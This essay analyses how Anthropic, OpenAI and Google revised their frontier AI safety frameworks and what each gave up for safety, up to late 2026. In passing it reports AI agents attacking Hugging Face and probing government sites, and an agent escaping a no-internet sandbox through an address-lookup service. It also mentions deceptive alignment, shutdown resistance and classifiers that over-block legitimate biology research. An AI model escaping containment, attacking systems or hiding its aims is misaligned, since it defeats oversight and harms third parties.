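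A less prominent change in version 3 is stronger evidence that companies loosen their rules as the rules begin to constrain them. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3 dropped the threshold, kept only a much higher one, and no longer required the affirmative case. Anthropic did publish a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, which covers some of what an affirmative case would have covered.

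### The defence from transparency

Anthropic's defence is that openness and outside review will do more good than a promise it would probably break. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must say if a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on this comparison, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it doesn't regard as hard commitments but will grade itself on in public.

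Williams and Freund came to accept much of this. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered huge costs or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. If the company was never going to pause, they preferred that it say so and publish its reasoning, rather than leave the promise in its rules and argue its way around it. They were less impressed that much of the system still depends on Anthropic's word, since the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

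Later revisions strengthened some of the checks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July the company committed to disclose every redaction in the public version. But it also stopped sharing the complete report with all its regular-clearance staff, and instead promised to share it with at least 200 employees. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not use its new power on the August report.

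The early Roadmap results are hard to judge. Within six weeks, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than getting results from them. To its credit, the company then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

Openness about a serious danger can replace a promise to pause only if a government, the staff or somebody else uses the information to make the company change course. Anthropic's new system therefore relies more heavily on outsiders, even though one of the company's reasons for dropping the promise was that governments had been slow to act.

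### OpenAI's revision

OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the release of a model only if its risk score was medium or lower after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that after the April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and that it might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

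The change to the ceiling was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI also changed what the scores meant. Under the old system, a model that could help someone make a weapon but reliably refused might have scored medium. OpenAI now classifies the same model as high because of what it can do, then decides whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Either system could allow the release, but the new one depends more on OpenAI's own judgement.

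OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also dropped persuasion from the dangers that could hold back a model's release. OpenAI said it would handle manipulation through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and by watching for misuse, which moves the check from before release to after it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's reading of the new text, found it clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company, but "totally inadequate" on misalignment overall. OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework wasn't much of a commitment. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework covered only dangers that somebody had already named and could measure, so a model that was dangerous in an unlisted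 way would pass.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices met new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document has risk tiers for cyber offence, mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the same four risks that appear in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its voluntary rules in 2025 and included it again a year later in a document written for regulators, not in response to competition.

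### Google's framework and its weapons pledge

Google DeepMind has mostly tightened its framework. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In February 2025 Google added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. That September it added the risks of harmful manipulation and of a model resisting shutdown or modification, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier.

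Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, is stricter again. According to ConductAtlas, a designated internal body must approve a written safety case before Google can release a model widely. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that the revision added a new group of capability levels and raised the security standard for misuse risks, with more protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The analysis judged the revision an improvement but found the new section on governance thin, with little accountability to anyone outside the company.

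A defender of the race to the top could cite this record, because Google tightened its rules while competing hard for customers. But there are other explanations. Google had signed the EU's code, which treats harmful manipulation as a major risk and was published two months before Google added the same category. As far as outsiders can tell, Google also hadn't yet had to hold back an important product because of its rules, and a company gives up little by tightening rules that don't restrict it.

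On 4 February 2025, the day it published the second version of its framework, Google also removed from its AI principles the whole list of uses of AI that it had said it would not pursue. It had written the list in 2018, after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The replacement text rules out much less. It commits Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

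Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a company blog post by pointing to a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work directly on technology that can kill people.

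Google cited competition more openly for this change than any company did for the others described here. It named competition between countries, but its commercial rivals were already allowing some military use. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban in January 2024, and American defence agencies had been using Claude since that year. The pledge had little to do with catastrophic risk as the frameworks define it, and someone who thinks democracies need AI weapons will regard its removal as an improvement. But it was a clear, public limit with a commercial cost, and Google dropped it once the market for military AI had grown. Companies can resist this pressure, as Anthropic later did when it kept two military limits at considerable cost.

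### How a low standard can spread

All three companies have made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the clause to growing competitive pressure to release models quickly. Google wrote in the second version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic widened its escape clause in 2024, then built much of version 3 of its policy around tying safeguards to rivals' behavior.

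A sensible argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, one company's restrictions may inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone. This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies follow it.

Suppose companies A and B each have a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and both block nearly all such requests. Company C then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. A can truthfully argue that dropping its own safeguards would add little danger, because anyone who wants this help can get it from C. Once A drops them, B can make the same argument and point to two unguarded models. All three companies can end up without safeguards even if none of them makes a false statement about its own contribution to the risk. If C later adds safeguards, A and B remain unguarded, and each can argue that restoring its safeguards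 alone would achieve nothing.

A company that may relax its safety rules whenever any rival is careless will probably be free to do so soon, and each additional rival makes this more likely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published frameworks, so each has at least eleven rivals. If each rival independently had a 10% chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without good safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 69%.

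OpenAI attached conditions that would slow this decline in standards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to confirm that the risks have really changed, admit publicly that it is adjusting, check that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In the example, these conditions might stop A from falling all the way to C's standard, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve a case based on rivals' models, which gives the decision to more people, but they are all within its own governance.

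Another clause in Version 3 works in the opposite direction. Under it, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. Williams and Freund single this out as support for a race to the top. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up, and the clause doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic more than they cost the rival.

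None of the three companies appears to have publicly invoked a rival clause to weaken a safeguard. So far, the main effect has been on what the companies promise. Anthropic gave up its promise to stop because of what careless competitors might do in future, which shows that a company can weaken its commitments because it expects low standards elsewhere, before those standards have spread.

### What the companies did under their rules

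Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and offered it to free users within days. It did not publish a safety report until 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, and it had made further promises about openness at the Seoul summit in 2024. It explained that the release was "experimental" and that it had tested the model beforehand.

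When the report arrived, outside experts complained that it contained too little, and Google published a fuller one later that month. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the thin documentation suggested a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone, but it showed that a company can put off its duty to report by calling a release experimental, even when millions of people can use the model.

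The complaints about OpenAI concern how little time it allows for safety testing. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, days before OpenAI revised its framework, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups now had days to test a new model, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

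OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can do in hours what used to take people weeks, but it is best at repeating tests that somebody has already designed. Testers still need time with the model to find unexpected abilities, some of which may not appear until the second month. Neither version of OpenAI's framework appears to set a minimum testing period, so the company could shorten its tests without breaking or changing its rules.

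Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is the best test so far of the company's claim that openness can substitute for a promise. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the AI models that screen for dangerous requests. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic makes its firmest unconditional promises. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A company that wanted only to reassure people would have left both out. But the gap also means that Anthropic fell short of its own safeguards for most of a year without knowing it, and a published policy can't prevent that.

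METR has twice criticised how Anthropic reports on automated AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level that matters for its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

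In its policy, Anthropic illustrates the threshold with a baseline in which a combined measure of computing power and efficiency grows ninefold in a year. Doubling the rate of progress would raise that to 81-fold, and 1.97 times the old rate would raise it to about 76-fold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately described the estimate but hid how close it was to the threshold. Anthropic had also left the sentence readers most needed, the one about possibly having passed the threshold, out of the public version.

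Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report covers, and METR did not accuse the company of hiding a clear breach. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive. The system exposed the problem within about three months because Anthropic had let METR see the private version.

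### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic changed the definition of this threshold twice in the months before the August report. In February it had described the threshold as AI progress that compressed two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April it clarified that it meant progress in AI abilities, not its researchers' productivity. On 8 July, a week before the date the report covers, it excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI's help, and AI keeps it at the old rate, AI has doubled the pace. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as met, because the overall trend isn't accelerating.

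Anthropic said this matched its original intention, which was to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The distinction is reasonable, but the changes also show how much freedom a company has when it writes a rule, interprets it and decides whether it applies.

In late October, Anthropic told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published its assessment, which put the current speed-up at about twofold. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

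Anthropic announced on 10 November, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that two days later there was no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had not said which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

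A rule that counts expected progress is stricter than one that requires proof, because by the time tests show an acceleration, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic deserves some credit for using the stricter rule. The declaration also supports the argument that the old rules discouraged honesty, since the company declared the threshold met nine months after dropping the burdensome consequences. Critics can answer that Anthropic was willing to make the declaration because so little now follows from it. Securities laws, which punish companies for misleading investors, may also have influenced the decision.

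At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive records of its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, but has not promised to meet it unilaterally. Under that standard, a developer would have to make a strong argument that neither a state-backed team nor the developer's own chief executive could steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself has no dangerous goals.

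It is unclear which of Anthropic's firmer duties have taken effect. The policy's compulsory outside review and its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, and the day before the announcement Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic could argue that its rate of progress has crossed the threshold, even though no particular model has yet. Even if a model qualified, Anthropic would have to delay only if the company had a clear lead or all its relevant competitors had contained the risk.

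Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and its implications, and that further reports would follow. As of early December, it had apparently not announced any delay in training or releasing models. Under its 2025 policy, crossing much the same threshold would have required security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model. If Anthropic could not provide that security, it would have had to pause or invoke the policy's escape clause.

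## What the companies gave up for safety

Costly choices are better evidence of what a company's leaders want than essays and policies, because a company can withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but can't recover sales it has turned away. A company that only marketed itself as safe would also publish warnings, but it would avoid any precaution that cost more than the reputation was worth. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) suspects Anthropic of being such a company. He calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and thinks slowing frontier development would protect the companies already at the frontier.

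Giving up a lot of money for safety can be much stronger evidence of a company's sincerity than publishing an essay on the dangers of AI. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or only marketing itself. If 95% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would publish such an essay, reading one raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to only 54%. If 60% of sincere companies but only 10% of insincere ones would give up $1 billion for safety, seeing a company do so raises the chance from 50% to 86%.

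A real sacrifice weakens the reinforcement claim because it counts against the idea that safety pays. If a company gives up $1 billion and never gets it back, its leaders look sincere, but caution has hurt the business. If the choice later earns $1.5 billion through greater trust, safety has paid, but a company that cared only about profit would have done the same. A defender can still say that commercial success lets a company afford such losses. Anthropic could survive losing $1 billion in 2026, whereas in 2023 its whole revenue was about a tenth of that.

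### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things Anthropic had done that sat badly with its reputation for safety. Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially and made AI safer, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Mowshowitz sets out both lists. Calvin's items fall into groups according to how Amodei answered them:

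- **Ordinary business.** Anthropic has its own chip design team and deals for $500 billion of computing power. It spends heavily on computing to speed up its own AI research, and Claude leads 26% of its AI development work. Amodei replied that all this predates his September call to slow down.
- **Necessary flexibility.** Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, and it wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules for models used inside the company.
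- **Things Anthropic could have handled better.** It told Congress that cases of Claude hacking strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, then retreated from that account. It commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It also shared a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

Amodei himself listed Anthropic's part in passing California's SB 53, its support for export controls, an essay on AI policy, and the clash with the Defense Department. The other items were its biology safeguards, the delay of Mythos, the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, detailed reports on its models, and the shares set aside for a public benefit fund.

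Amodei thinks that what Anthropic gave up for safety far outweighs Calvin's complaints, but the two can't be measured on the same scale. Amodei lists what Anthropic lost, while Calvin mostly lists things it did to go faster, and a company can do a lot of both. Calling some of the actions Calvin criticises ordinary business does not answer someone who thinks ordinary business at the frontier is the danger. Amodei's fuller answer is that much of what Calvin criticises follows from Anthropic's strategy of setting an example from the frontier, but anyone who rejects that strategy is unlikely to accept the spending that follows from it.

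Some of the nine choices Amodei lists also cost little. Publishing an essay costs a company of Anthropic's size almost nothing, unless it angers a customer or a government. Amodei also chose the list himself, and it leaves out every sacrifice that Anthropic considered and decided against. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices came at substantial cost and does not regard them as schemes. But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, which the public could not easily see, compelled Anthropic to act as it did. The more expensive choices need to be checked individually.

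### Holding back models and answers to prevent misuse

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. Until June, it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. In June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, it made a model of that class generally available. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

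He gave no dollar figure. Anthropic's revenue from February to May was very roughly $11 billion, going by its quarterly results, so if a general release would have raised sales by 10%, the delay cost about $1.1 billion in revenue. The true figure could be much lower, because Anthropic may not have had the computing power to serve a large new model to everyone. In the following quarter it paid high prices for $5 billion of computing on short contracts, which suggests that capacity was scarce. Anthropic could also use the model in its own research before releasing it to the public, so the delay may have reduced sales without slowing work on the model's successor.

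The delay also had some commercial advantages. Customers heard for months that the model was too powerful to sell, and the partners' work gave people who defend important networks a reason to be grateful to Anthropic. Still, a profit-seeking company with a clear lead and eager customers would normally sell, perhaps at a high price to limit demand. The delay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders took the danger seriously.

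The restraint did not stop the capability from spreading. By October, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The restraint was useful mainly because it gave defenders four months to repair software before the public had a Mythos-class model, and eight months before a Chinese model came close.

OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer, and on 7 August it slowed work on its Astra model because of what the model might do in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so the government does not seem to have ordered the delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced Astra as the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools,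 a model at that level can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks after the announced slowdown. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was then so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Five more weeks of that demand would have brought in some revenue, but a company short of computing power might have had to turn many customers away in August too.

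OpenAI's own framework already called for stronger safeguards at this level. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the policy institute GovAI, thought OpenAI's slowdown broadly fitted that framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Anthropic's example may also have made it easier for OpenAI to hold Astra back, but OpenAI is not known to have given Mythos as the reason.

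The biology safeguards have cost Anthropic money for longer. Since May 2025 the company has used classifiers to block requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, but they also block some legitimate research. Biologists joke about how strict the classifiers are, and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic, according to Amodei. He wrote in January 2026 that classifiers made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models. For a model that costs $1 billion a year to run, that would be nearly $50 million, not counting revenue from any lost customers.

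Amodei says Anthropic has seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with dangerous biology, and has blocked possible attempts at misuse. Even a selfish company would have some reason to act on that evidence, since an attack traced to Claude could ruin it. But the safeguards go further than many paying customers want, so Anthropic loses business every day. This continuing loss makes the safeguards more persuasive than a single announcement, although the eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August means it was losing business while some of the protection was missing.

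OpenAI applied similar biology protections to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, two months after Anthropic released its first model with the stricter safeguards. Both companies had already written such measures into their frameworks, so the timing is weak evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic. Amodei has worried that rivals could save money by dropping their classifiers, since as of January no rule required companies to keep them. If competitors can still win sales by pointing out that Anthropic's safeguards are stricter, its example has not persuaded them to be equally strict.

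### Refusing Chinese-controlled customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by firms in China or other countries where it does not offer Claude, wherever those companies operate. It already did not sell Claude inside China, but foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could still buy it. The Financial Times reported an Anthropic executive's estimate that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

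This loss was larger relative to Anthropic's size at the time than it sounds now. The company's sales in that quarter were $1.38 billion, or about $5.5 billion a year, so losing $200 million would have cut annual revenue by between 3% and 4%. A company growing quickly can replace such customers, but it still gives up the money they would have paid.

Anthropic may also have had stronger motives besides safety for this policy than for its biology safeguards. Chinese developers train their own models on Claude's answers, and refusing to sell to their parent companies makes that harder, which protects Anthropic's lead. The policy also matched political opinion in Washington, though it evidently did not protect Anthropic much from the Defense Department a few months later.

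Whether the refusal made AI safer depends on one's view of geopolitics. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can force companies to share data with the state, and that authoritarian governments should not get powerful AI first. Someone more worried about the race might reply that cutting off the other side raises what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman called enmity, which reduces safety in their model. Of the costly choices on Amodei's list, this one has the least settled connection to catastrophic risk.

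OpenAI began blocking use of its API from China in July 2024. Anthropic later went further by restricting access based on who owned the customer. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has since moved away from Anthropic's position on export controls and stopped supporting them.

### OpenAI's training pauses

The choices that appear to have cost OpenAI the most in 2026 addressed loss of control and came after accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that on 18 August its largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller-scale training, other research and product work continued. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in building new safeguards.

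OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the company promised not to bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its work the monitoring covers, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost.

The new controls proved insufficient within weeks. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could still reach a service for looking up web addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September and stopped training its most advanced models again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at the company, as saying that "all inference for our most capable models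 remains stopped". Inference means running a model that already exists, so OpenAI had also paused its use of these models. It said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and after further attempts to break the system.

No government appears to have ordered the pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump said around the same time that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But OpenAI was under heavy pressure from lawmakers and experts, and it had just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. If it had kept training and another agent had done serious harm, it would have found that decision very hard to defend in court.

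OpenAI's motives therefore resemble those of a manufacturer that stops a machine after it injures somebody, because stopping is expensive but carrying on might have cost more. The shortage of computing power also reduces what OpenAI gave up, since chips not training a new model can serve customers of an old one. Siddiqui connects the shortage to the pause, describing a company that was considering a pause for safety while it froze new subscriptions for lack of capacity.

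In November Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They do not appear to have quantified this. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told The Verge that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race" and that companies don't do it lightly. Apollo is one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, but his comment would apply to any of OpenAI's rivals too.

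Anthropic did not slow down in response to the first pause, and said in August that it did not need to, The Next Web reports. Anthropic could reasonably say that OpenAI was fixing a problem of its own. But an advocate of the race to the top would hope for more, since OpenAI was giving something up for safety and Anthropic, the company that most recommends learning from good examples, declined to follow.

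### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic did delay a training run later in the year. On 30 November, twenty days after declaring that Anthropic had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, Amodei announced. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The delay of at least six weeks was primarily to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the decision.

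That makes it a purer case of voluntary caution than OpenAI's pauses. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that push the frontier to projects such as alignment. It also adopted a waiting period, described as an experiment, of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei acknowledged that this was far shorter than the 60 days he had called for, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

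Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where he works. He suspects that this estimate is slightly too low.

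The two judgements can both be right because they are about different things. The next product may well arrive six weeks late and cost Anthropic sales. But the company's other research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than the November run would have, and Anthropic recovers much of the lost progress. If safety research near the end halves the risk every six months, six extra weeks of it would cut the risk by about 15%, while two and a half days would cut it by less than 1%. Even these figures assume that everyone else slows down too.

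Lifland rates the 14-day wait more highly. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. The wait works better because it interrupts the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. If six more generations of Claude came before the decisive one, as he imagines, the waits would total 84 days.

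Anthropic had other reasons to accept a delay. Better security also protects its most valuable property from theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the announcement came eleven days after the company's shares began trading, in an offering that raised $81 billion. The announcement was therefore too late to affect the price at which Anthropic sold the shares. On LessWrong, a reader calling himself Archimedes asked whether outsiders could tell the delay from an ordinary gap between training runs, during which the company would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway.

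Other readers thought Anthropic was unlikely to have faked the delay. One argued that faking it would throw away trust for very little gain, and another expected that an insider would expose it. These are decent reasons to believe the delay is real, but they are little evidence of how much Anthropic gave up, because a company could truthfully announce a delay in which it gave up almost nothing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but considers even its best practice badly inadequate for superintelligence. On that view, Anthropic could be sincere about every item on Amodei's list and still be making the world more dangerous. By early December it was too soon to say whether any rival would postpone a run in response.

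### What Google held back

Google's restraint was most visible before the chatbot race began. It kept LaMDA to a limited demonstration while OpenAI prepared ChatGPT. In May 2022 it announced Imagen, a system that makes pictures from written descriptions, but withheld the code and a public demonstration because of the risk of misuse and harmful stereotypes. Three months later the start-up Stability AI released a comparable system that anyone could download. By November Google was letting people try a limited version of Imagen in a test app.

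Google's loss from its caution over LaMDA is unusually clear, since a smaller company took the lead in a market that Google might have had to itself. But Google also had commercial reasons to hesitate. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on search advertisements, and an unreliable one could damage the search engine's reputation. A monopolist protecting its business might therefore have behaved much like a company concerned about safety.

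Google DeepMind also had mixed commercial and safety motives when it announced AlphaFold 3, a model of how proteins interact with other molecules, in May 2024. It consulted more than 50 experts on biosecurity and other matters, and at first let scientists use the model only through a website that limited what they could do. A senior researcher told Nature that the company had to balance access against the interests of Isomorphic Labs, its sister company, which uses the technology to develop drugs. Google DeepMind released the code for academic use in November. The restriction may have reduced the risk of misuse, but it also helped Google's business, so it is weak evidence that the company gave something up for safety.

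These cases are older and mostly smaller than those at Anthropic and OpenAI, and they concern misuse or ordinary harm more than loss of control. They are a poor guide to what Google would give up in the race of late 2026. According to Trent, Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September call to slow frontier AI development, but agreeing in public requires very little sacrifice. A company can also postpone a model without announcing the delay, and outsiders would see only a later launch.

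### Which costs outsiders can check

Outsiders can usually confirm that a company did something, but not what it lost by doing so.

| Choice | Main risk | What outsiders can check | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos delay | Misuse | The date of general release and the limits on access before it | When the model was ready, how far ahead it was, and the sales lost |
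| Anthropic's biology safeguards | Misuse | Which harmless requests Claude refuses | The computing cost and the customers lost |
| OpenAI's slower release of Astra | Misuse | The announcement and the launch | When OpenAI would otherwise have launched it |
| Anthropic's refusal of Chinese-controlled customers | Geopolitics | The written rule, and whether particular companies lose access | The revenue lost |
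| OpenAI's training pauses | Loss of control | Very little beyond the announcements | What stopped, for how long, and at what cost |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Loss of control and theft | Eventually, the date of the next model | The original schedule, and what the computers did instead |

OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's delayed run are the hardest for outsiders to check, because the companies train their models in private. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic, and several assessors have narrower access at OpenAI. Anthropic could let METR confirm when it had planned to start the run and how it used the computing power in the meantime, then publish the answer without revealing anything about how it trains its models. OpenAI could ask its assessors to do the same the next time it pauses training, which it has said it expects to have to do.

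## Asking for limits that bind every company

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for limits on AI development that every company would have to obey. In doing so, they concede that commercial pressure does not remove all of the danger. Such limits would add little if customers, recruits and other companies' good examples already made companies careful enough.

The earlier invented example of two rival companies also shows what a law can add. Being careful was worth 8 to a company if its rival was careful too and 0 if the rival cut corners. Cutting corners was worth 6 if the rival was careful and 3 if the rival cut corners too. A company that expects its rival to cut corners therefore does better to cut them too. A good example can change that expectation. But if a law imposes a fine worth 4 for cutting corners, the 6 becomes 2 and the 3 becomes −1, so the company does better by being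 careful whatever it expects its rival to do.

Anthropic's defenders answer that changing the law was always the last step of the race to the top. Amodei lists advocacy for "appropriate societal guardrails" as part of the theory on which he helped found Anthropic. OpenAI's *Governance of Superintelligence*, published in May 2023, also called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and suggested that developers might agree to cap how fast frontier capability grows each year.

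When a successful company calls for regulation, it may be using its influence to get strong laws, or it may only want to look responsible. In either case, the market alone is not enough to make AI safe. A company that wants strong laws should support particular bills, including ones that cost it money. One that only wants to look responsible can praise regulation in general while opposing the bills that legislators write.

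### What the companies told lawmakers

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train, was the hardest early test of companies' calls for binding limits. It would have required developers to have a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

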